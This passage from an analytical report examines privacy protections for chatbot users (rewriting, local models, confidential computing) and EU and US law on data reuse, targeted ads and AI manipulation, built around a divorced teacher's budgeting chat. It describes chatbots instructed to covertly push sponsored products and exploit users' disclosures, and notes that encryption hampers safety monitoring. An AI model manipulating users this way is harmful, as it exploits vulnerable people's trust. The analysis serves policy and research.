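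*Need to Know* (2026) instead trains a rewriter to remove sensitive details that the task doesn't need. GPT-4o answers the reworded question, and a small model on the user's side uses that answer to write the final reply. A judge compares this reply with GPT-4o's answer to the original message, seeing the two in both orders so that position doesn't decide the outcome.

Such systems reduce response quality somewhat and still expose some private information. An earlier one, PAPILLON, built by Siyan and colleagues in 2025, maintained high response quality for 85.5% of queries but leaked 7.5% of the private information to the remote model. About one answer in seven fell short of high quality, which might be acceptable for a cover letter but not for a question about mixing medicines.

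Rewording should protect against manipulation better than redaction does, because it can remove facts that are irrelevant to the question but useful for applying pressure. If the teacher asks which lease she can afford, the rewriter could drop her poor sleep and her dread of anything complicated, but it would have to keep her single salary. The details that make the advice useful would often also make a sales pitch effective, and no rewriter can remove them without making the advice worse.

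Personal details withheld from the remote model can also be added to its reply at the last step. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) sorts the details in a message into ones to keep, replace with something general, or remove. After the remote model replies, a trusted local model uses the original message to make the reply more specific and "naturally personalized". The local model is also instructed to preserve the reply's conclusions and tone unless the private context clearly requires a correction. This is sensible if the remote model is impartial, but if it recommended a sponsor's lease, the local model could make that recommendation more convincing by adding the teacher's circumstances, even though the remote provider never learned them.

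### Running the whole model locally

If the whole model runs on the user's device, nothing leaks to a provider, but the answers are worse. *LLM-Redactor* uses a model with 3 billion weights, which can't match the best remote models on complex tasks. Its software therefore answers trivial requests on the device and sends complex ones to a remote service, so the guarantee of zero leakage covers only the trivial ones. People probably disclose most when they have a complicated problem, so the software may send away many of the conversations they would most like to keep private.

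A model that runs on the user's device can tailor its arguments to anything she types, and it could store a profile of her there for years. Its developer could also have trained it to favour particular products. But if the app doesn't send reports back, the developer can't see how she responds and adjust the next pitch.

Local models might persuade less simply because they are lower quality. In the British experiments, the amount of computation used to train a model affected persuasion more than tailoring did, so moving from a large remote model to a small local one could weaken political persuasion more than deleting the user's profile would. But a small model can still be persuasive if a developer adds a second model that picks its most persuasive replies.

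### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to combine the privacy of a local model with the quality of a remote one. The model runs on the provider's servers inside a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The hardware encrypts the data there and keeps the server's operator from reading it, even during processing. Before sending anything, the user's device can request proof from the hardware of which software is running, a check known as attestation.

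Running a model in a protected environment slows it down but doesn't change the model, so the quality of its answers shouldn't change either. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) ran Llama 2 models in protected environments on ordinary processors and found that this reduced the rate of text generation by less than 10% and increased delay by less than 20%. On Nvidia's H100 graphics chips, the rate fell by 4–8%, with smaller losses at larger workloads.

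In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that the protection reduced output per second on Nvidia's newer B200 chips by only 1–3% when they configured the software well, and by 30–40% with standard software. The researchers work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a low figure, but they ran the tests with and without the protection on the same machine and changed nothing else. The slowdown can also depend on how a provider uses its servers. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites work by Martinez Ibarra and colleagues in which protected servers took longer to switch between models.

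Speed is therefore no longer much of an objection to confidential computing. A more serious objection is that it makes safety monitoring harder. A provider that can't read conversations can't search them for patterns of misuse, which Anthropic now retains data to do. The provider could run automated checks inside the protected environment, but its staff would have trouble investigating the results.

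Encryption alone does not stop a model from persuading. The model would write the teacher the same tailored reply whether or not it ran in a protected environment. The provider could still instruct it to recommend a sponsor's lease, as the researchers instructed the chatbots that sold books. The provider would lose its view of the conversation, which would make it harder to learn which pitches work or to combine her disclosures with other data. The provider would keep that view if the software sent memories or advertising topics to ordinary storage outside the protected environment.

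Attestation could be more useful than encryption here. If a provider published its code and its standing instructions to the model, outside experts could check them for sales instructions and for any way for data in memory to reach the advertising software. A user's device could then confirm that the server was running the version the experts had checked. The experts would still have to test the model's behaviour, since training can make a model favour a product without written instructions.

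## What privacy and manipulation law restricts

Most of the limits described so far are voluntary, so a provider can remove them. The law can make some of them compulsory, but each law covers only part of the process. Privacy law governs whether a company may collect and reuse what a user tells a chatbot. Other rules govern how the company chooses advertisements for that user and tries to influence their decisions.

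The teacher's budgeting message is a good test because it is ordinary. She mentioned her divorce, her single salary, her poor sleep and her dread of anything complicated. Suppose she lives in the European Union and a company wants to use those remarks to sell her a car lease.

### Collecting and reusing what she wrote

The GDPR (official text on EUR-Lex) applies to all four remarks and requires a company to have a legal basis for each use of personal data. The company can justify answering the teacher's question as necessary to perform its contract with her. Advertising isn't necessary for planning a budget, so to use her remark about the lease for advertising, the company would have to rely on her consent or on its own "legitimate interests", which count only if her interests and rights do not override them.

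Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. If a company provides a service only to users who agree to a use of their data that the service doesn't need, their consent may not count as freely given.

In 2025, Italy's data protection authority imposed a €5 million fine on Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, partly for failing to identify a legal basis for processing users' data.

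Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing special-category data, with ten exceptions. The exception most useful to a chatbot company is explicit consent for a specified purpose. Divorce and income are not special categories, so the facts a leasing company would want most have weaker protection.

| Entry in the teacher's profile | Status under the GDPR | What the company would probably need before using it to choose an advertisement |
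|---|---|---|
| "User is recently divorced" | Ordinary personal data | Consent |
| "User budgets on a single income" | Ordinary personal data | Consent |
| "User prefers simple explanations" | Ordinary personal data | Consent |
| "User has trouble sleeping" | Health data | Explicit consent |
| "User may have anxiety" (inferred) | Health data, even if the inference is wrong | Explicit consent |

Article 9 has no exception for performing a contract. Read strictly, it would require a chatbot to have the teacher's explicit consent before considering her poor sleep, even when giving the budgeting advice she asked for.

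Purpose limitation restricts how a company can reuse personal data. To decide whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one, the company must consider the link between the two, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for the person, and any safeguards. Advising the teacher on a lease she has asked about is close to the original purpose of helping her budget, but selling her a lease is much further from it and could leave her with payments she can't afford. If the company named advertising as a purpose before she typed anything, however, it can argue that it isn't reusing the data. Purpose limitation then gives her little protection, and she depends on the rules for valid consent.

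The GDPR also requires data minimization, which means processing only the data needed for a given purpose. Article 25 requires companies to make this the default, both in how much data they collect and in how long they store it. One could plausibly object that turning on AI memory by default conflicts with this requirement. A provider could answer that remembering is part of the service, and the dispute would then be about how to describe the product.

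After the event, the teacher can have wrong entries corrected, and Loomba and Leong treat a chatbot's mistaken inference as an ordinary accuracy problem under these rules. She can have data erased if she withdraws her consent and the company has no other legal ground for keeping it. Her right to object to direct marketing is stronger because the company can't weigh its own interests against it. Once she objects, the company must stop using her data for that purpose, including related profiling.

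Article 22 will seldom apply to persuasion because it restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It would apply if software refused the teacher a lease, but not if software persuaded her to sign one, because she would be making the decision.

### Rulings on sensitive data and advertising

In 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that publishing data that can indirectly reveal sexual orientation counts as processing special-category data (C-184/20). It reasoned that the stricter protection for this category would otherwise lose much of its effect. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, which an ethics commission then published online. The declarations named spouses and partners, and readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation from a partner's name.

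The case concerned publication, but its reasoning applies easily to profiles. In 2024, the Court held in C-21/23 that an online order for a non-prescription medicine sold only in pharmacies is health data, even though the customer might be buying it for someone else. The question about sleeping pills in the earlier example would very likely count as health data too.

Case C-252/21 (2023) began when Germany's competition authority objected to Meta combining Facebook data with data from other websites and apps. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the EU Court of Justice held that Meta could not justify this processing by claiming personalized advertising as a legitimate interest. It also held that a company's dominance does not by itself invalidate consent, though it may affect how freely people choose. Users must be able to refuse data uses that the service doesn't need without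 giving up the whole service, if necessary by paying an appropriate fee for an equivalent version.

The ruling's scope is disputed. Barczentewicz, in *The CJEU’s Decision in Meta’s Competition Case Part 2*, argues that it did not definitively settle whether Meta could rely on legitimate interests or consent for personalized advertising. Even if he is right, a chatbot company that selected advertisements based on users' intimate conversations without asking them would take a considerable legal risk.

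Two other parts of the judgment matter more for chatbots. The ban on processing special-category data applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was looking for it, so it covers a false inference that the teacher has anxiety just as it covers a true one. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, the ban covers the whole set.

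A chat history is very likely to be such a set. Zaman and Hoque found health information in about 21% of conversations. If every conversation had that same chance, independently of the others, ten conversations would have a 91% chance of including some (1 − 0.79¹⁰). Some people mention their health far more than others, but most long histories will contain something sensitive. A provider that wants to treat the rest as ordinary data needs to separate out the sensitive parts reliably, which ChatGPT's earlier memory system did not do.

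The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought the last case, C-446/21. The advisory opinion that preceded the judgment, *Maximilian Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* (Rantos, 2024), lists the issues as purpose limitation, data minimization and sensitive data that a person has made public. In October 2024, the Court ruled that data minimization prevents a social network from using all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising without time limits or distinctions by type of data. Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event, but that did not entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation for advertising.

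The ruling itself set no time limit. Using ten years of a person's chats to choose a car advertisement would be hard to defend, but it remains open whether six months would be too long.

OpenAI's decision to launch in the EU without personalized advertisements is consistent with a cautious reading of these cases. Even there, however, its software uses the current conversation to choose an advertisement. The GDPR's definition of profiling covers any automated use of personal data to evaluate somebody's economic situation, health or interests, however recent the data is. A newspaper can place an advertisement beside an article about divorce without using any information about the reader, but when the teacher describes her own divorce, the topic is also a fact about her, so choosing an advertisement by topic may still be profiling.

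### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. One amendment would narrow the definition of personal data. Another, Article 88c, concerned processing personal data to develop and operate AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest, according to a paper by the Council of the EU.

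The member states resisted much of this at first. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026 that they opposed Article 88c. A compromise text in May deleted three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Truth on the Market had supported the reforms, but it argued that regulators had already turned the GDPR into a "law of everything" and expected them to interpret any new exemptions narrowly.

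EU member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data but allows sensitive data to be used to train AI models, with safeguards. The GDPR remains unchanged for now because the European Parliament still has to settle its own position before the institutions can negotiate a final text.

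noyb's *AI* (2026) gives a much more alarming account of the October text. The group, which Schrems founded, says that Article 88c has survived as Article 88bis and would make it automatically lawful to process personal data "in the context of AI", with no need to ask for consent. The text refers to users' existing right to object, but noyb argues that this adds nothing because the right would apply anyway.

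If noyb is right about the wording, a company could argue that the article covers software that chooses advertisements, since that is also AI, and that it no longer needs the teacher's permission in advance. But a legal basis is only one of the GDPR's requirements. The law also requires purpose limitation and data minimization, and it gives people the right to stop direct marketing, so noyb's "virtually no restrictions" probably overstates the change. The main effect would be that users have to find out how their data is used and object, whereas companies now have to ask them first.

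### Rules on targeted advertisements

The GDPR lets people consent to advertising based on their health. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, is stricter. Article 26(3) bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses special-category data, such as health data, even if the user consents. The DSA also bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors.

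The DSA's rules for online platforms are hard to apply to chatbots. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public. Facebook fits this definition, but a chatbot doesn't spread a private conversation to the public.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with extra duties, such as assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights, elections and users' well-being, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The maximum fine is 6% of global revenue, according to the Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

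The designation does not bring ChatGPT under the ban in Article 26(3), at least as the law is worded, because that article refers to platforms and not search engines. The ban could apply to Meta AI when chats influence advertisements on Facebook or Instagram, which are platforms. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reported the Commission's view that large AI models could fall under the DSA when they are part of a service the Commission has already designated. The protection for the teacher's remark about poor sleep could therefore depend on which company's assistant she used. The ban does not cover her divorce or her income in either case.

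It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only part of its audience, and that an ordinary chat may not search the web. They argue that the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If that argument fails, the teacher's budgeting conversation might fall outside the assessment unless ChatGPT searched the web during it.

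OpenAI will have to include its advertising system in the assessment and publish a searchable archive showing who paid for each advertisement, when it ran and the main criteria used to target it. Researchers could find a leasing company's "single income" version there, but not what a particular person had said before seeing it. Approved researchers will be able to request further data about systemic risks. If regulators accept steering as a systemic risk, these researchers could then use real records to run the test of personalized steering proposed earlier.

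Regulation 2024/900, most of which has applied since October 2025, specifically covers political advertisements. A company may use personal data to target online political advertisements only if it collected the data directly from the person and she has explicitly consented to its use specifically for political advertising. Even then, the targeting may not involve profiling based on special-category data, which includes political opinions. After C-184/20, this ban should also cover opinions that software has inferred.

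With the teacher's consent, a party could target her because she lives on one salary, but not because a model inferred that she leans left. The rule has little immediate effect on ChatGPT, since OpenAI doesn't accept political advertisements. Google and Meta stopped carrying them in the EU when the regulation took effect, blaming its complexity. The regulation is also about political actors and campaigns, so if a chatbot favours a candidate because of how a company trained it, with no campaign involved, its answer probably doesn't count as political advertising.

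### Manipulation under the AI Act

Data protection and advertising rules restrict what a company may know and whom it may target. Two bans in the EU's AI Act restrict how AI systems influence people, in politics as well as sales. They have applied since 2 February 2025 (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique meets three conditions. It must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

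Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not deception.

The Commission's non-binding guidelines are meant to distinguish these practices from ordinary persuasion. DLA Piper (2025) summarizes lawful persuasion under the guidelines as presenting arguments that appeal to reason and emotions while explaining the system's objectives and how it works. Even a tailored emotional appeal is therefore acceptable if the system discloses its objectives. A budgeting assistant with hidden instructions to sell a sponsor's lease would not meet this condition. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* adds that complying with the GDPR should reduce the risk of manipulation.

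A system that fails to qualify as lawful persuasion is illegal only if the harm is also significant. Suppose the assistant reminds the teacher how tired she is, falsely claims that the offer ends tonight, and sells her a lease that costs €60 a month more than a similar one elsewhere. Over three years she would lose €2,160. That is a serious sum for someone on a single salary, but a regulator would have to argue that it counts as significant harm, and the company would argue that it is minor compared with the physical and psychological injuries that clearly qualify.

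It is also debatable whether her situation counts as a vulnerability. The law firm Wiggin cites two examples from the guidelines: chatbots that seem to offer mental health support but exploit their users, and an algorithm that targets people in low-income postcodes with predatory financial products. Under the guidelines, temporary circumstances such as heavy debt can count, but it is less clear that experiences anyone may have, such as loneliness, do. The woman with the credit card debt has a better case than the teacher, who has a job and is getting over a divorce.

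### Consumer law and known misfortunes

For ordinary sales, the older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 may be more useful. It bans some practices outright, without requiring proof of harm. One is falsely claiming that an offer is available only for a very limited time, so the assistant's lie about tonight's deadline would be illegal even if the teacher ignored it. Another is failing to disclose paid placement in search results. The chatbots that secretly promoted sponsored books would probably have broken that rule if they had been selling to European consumers. A clear label would have prevented this particular breach, although labels had only a small and uncertain effect in that experiment.

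Other practices are unfair only if they are likely to cause consumers to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Courts normally ask how an average consumer would respond. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive, courts can assess highly personalized practices by asking how a single person in the consumer's position would respond, a test that suits chatbots well.

Article 9 of the directive requires a court deciding whether a sales practice is aggressive to consider whether the trader knew of and exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Of all European rules, this one comes closest to covering the misuse of a disclosure. A stored entry such as "User is recently divorced" would help prove what the company knew.

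But the company that has the personal information may not be the one selling the product. A leasing company that advertises on ChatGPT doesn't receive the teacher's chats, so it may not know about her divorce. OpenAI's software has that information, but OpenAI isn't selling the lease. A court could treat OpenAI as acting on the leasing company's behalf, or as a trader in its own right because it sells the advertising, though neither is obvious. The rule applies more clearly when a lender or insurer runs its own chatbot.

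### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, and its health privacy law, HIPAA, does not usually cover what people tell a general chatbot. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. This gives legal force to promises that companies make voluntarily. If OpenAI let advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers while telling users that it didn't, the FTC could take action over the false statement. The agency took similar action in 2023 against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that had promised to keep users' health information private but shared some of it with Facebook and other companies for advertising. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million and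 to stop sharing health data for advertising.

This approach protects people only to the extent that the company has promised to protect them. A company that tells users it will choose advertisements based on their conversations isn't deceiving them. The FTC warned in 2024 that quietly rewriting a privacy policy to allow new uses of old data could be unfair or deceptive. That would restrain a company that wanted to put the teacher's past chats to a new use, but it would not stop the company from applying new terms to what she writes afterwards.

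A practice can be unfair even if the company broke no promise. The FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. A small loss to a large number of people can count as substantial. For the lease, the second requirement is harder to meet because the teacher could have compared prices.

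In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions, including how the companies make money from users' engagement and how they use or share personal information from conversations. The inquiry focuses on children and teenagers. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, but the answers could give the agency evidence that outside researchers lack.

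States have gone further. About twenty have general privacy laws, most of which let people opt out of targeted advertising. These laws typically define targeted advertising as ads based on a person's activity across different companies' websites and apps. They usually exempt ads based on a current search or on activity within a company's own service, so a person who opts out could still see ads in ChatGPT that OpenAI chose based on her past ChatGPT conversations. California's privacy law does give people rights over inferred traits because, as Loomba and Leong point out, it treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information.

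More specific state laws vary widely in how much they would help the teacher if she lived there:

| State law | What it restricts | Would it affect the lease pitch? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, My Health My Data Act (2023) | Collecting or sharing health data, including inferred health data, without consent unless a requested service needs it | Her poor sleep, yes; her divorce and salary, no |
| Maryland, Online Data Privacy Act (in force since October 2025) | Using sensitive data unless strictly necessary for a service the person requested; selling it at all | Her poor sleep, probably; her salary, much less |
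| Utah, H.B. 452 (2025) | Selling what users tell mental-health chatbots, or using it to choose or customize most advertisements | Only if the chatbot offers mental-health help |
| California, S.B. 243 (in force since January 2026) | Companion chatbots that pose as people, lack a procedure for suicidal users or fail to protect minors | No |
| Texas, Responsible AI Governance Act (in force since January 2026) | AI intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime | No |

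Utah's law addresses tailored persuasion most directly. It bars the supplier of a mental-health chatbot from using what a person types to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it. The only exception is advertising for the chatbot itself. The ban applies without proof that the user was manipulated or harmed, and it covers remarks made in the current conversation as well as stored profiles. The supplier must also label any advertisement in the conversation.

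The law applies only to mental-health chatbots, which it defines as systems that hold conversations like those with a therapist and that the supplier presents, or a reasonable person would regard, as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. A general assistant that helps with budgets would not normally qualify, even though people often tell such assistants about their worries. Extending the definition to every chatbot would cover those conversations, but it would also prohibit advertisements chosen based on harmless requests for recipes.

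California's companion chatbot law allows people to sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which could make it easier to enforce than a law that relies on a busy regulator. But a chatbot that met all its requirements could still remember that a user is lonely and use that to sell her a subscription.

### How well the rules fit conversation

Consent works best when people know what they are agreeing to share. The teacher probably accepted a privacy policy months before she knew she would divorce, and she then disclosed details one at a time because each helped with the task. Asking for consent again each time she revealed something personal would be too disruptive, since Karnam and colleagues found personal data in 22% of turns.

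It would be better to ask for consent when the company first wants to use a detail for something else. The teacher could sensibly answer "May we use what you told us about your income to choose advertisements?", and such questions would come up far less often. The GDPR's requirement of specific consent already supports this approach, though a company can satisfy it with a much vaguer request. Asking would not help with inferred traits that the company has failed to recognize as personal or sensitive.

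Privacy law, like memory controls, offers weak protection within a single conversation, because minimization, retention limits and the right to erasure have little effect on the next reply. The GDPR requires processing to be fair, and a regulator could argue that using someone's exhaustion against them is unfair, but fairness is a vague standard to build a case on. Consumer law and the AI Act matter much more for persuasion that uses only the current chat. Such persuasion may be a large part of the problem, because in the experiments a chatbot without a profile was nearly as persuasive as one with a profile.

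Manipulation law, by contrast, can apply to a single reply, but someone has to prove what effect that reply had. The book experiment shows how hard this is to prove for any one person. The sales pitch raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book from 26.8% to 61.2%, so at least 56% of those who chose one after the pitch did so because of it (34.4 ÷ 61.2). Nobody can tell which people those were, and without such an experiment a court could not estimate the percentage either.

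Proving that a profile changed the outcome would be harder still, because a profile usually adds so little to the persuasive effect. But the AI Act's ban on deceptive techniques does not require this proof. Regulators have to show that the system as a whole distorted behaviour, and evidence that it used a person's weakness can support the case but is not essential. They can also rely on the company's objective, which may be clear from its instructions to the model.

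Evidence of how a chatbot pressured a customer can be lost because privacy law encourages companies to delete the conversations that contain it. Keeping the model's standing instructions, its advertising rules and a small sample of conversations with identifying details removed would preserve much of this evidence and intrude less on privacy than keeping everything.

### Objections to stricter rules

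People often want a chatbot to use what it knows about them. A rule that kept the teacher's salary out of any conversation about cars would also prevent the chatbot from warning her that she can't afford the lease. Purpose limitation handles this better than a general ban on memory, because it permits uses close to the reason she disclosed the information. It works less well when the same assistant gives honest advice about affordability and earns a commission on the result.

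The need to fund free access is a fair argument against banning advertisements, but it doesn't show that advertisements need to use a person's most sensitive disclosures. OpenAI evidently thought advertisements were worth launching in Europe without stored profiles.

In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech is the more serious obstacle to regulation. Under the Supreme Court's 1980 *Central Hudson* decision, the government may ban misleading commercial speech, so it can ban false deadlines. To restrict truthful commercial speech, it must show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

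In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that barred drug companies from using a doctor's prescribing records to tailor sales pitches without that doctor's consent. Vermont objected, in part, that the tailored pitches worked too well. The Court held that a government can't restrict speech because it finds the speech too persuasive.

A ban on tailoring a truthful sales pitch to somebody's chat history would face a similar challenge. The small added effect of tailoring in experiments would not help the state, because it is poor evidence that a ban would directly reduce manipulation. A law based on confidentiality would have a better chance of being upheld. The Court objected that Vermont had singled out marketers while letting many others use the records, and suggested that a broader privacy rule with a few justified exceptions would have been easier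 to defend. Utah can argue that people speak to a mental-health chatbot as they would to a therapist, and its law also restricts the sale of what they say, whoever the buyer is.

Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's words count as protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character Technologies over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they do. If courts decide that they are protected, rules on political conversation would be the most vulnerable to legal challenge, because political speech has stronger protection than advertising. A requirement to disclose who paid for a recommendation would be much easier to defend than a ban.
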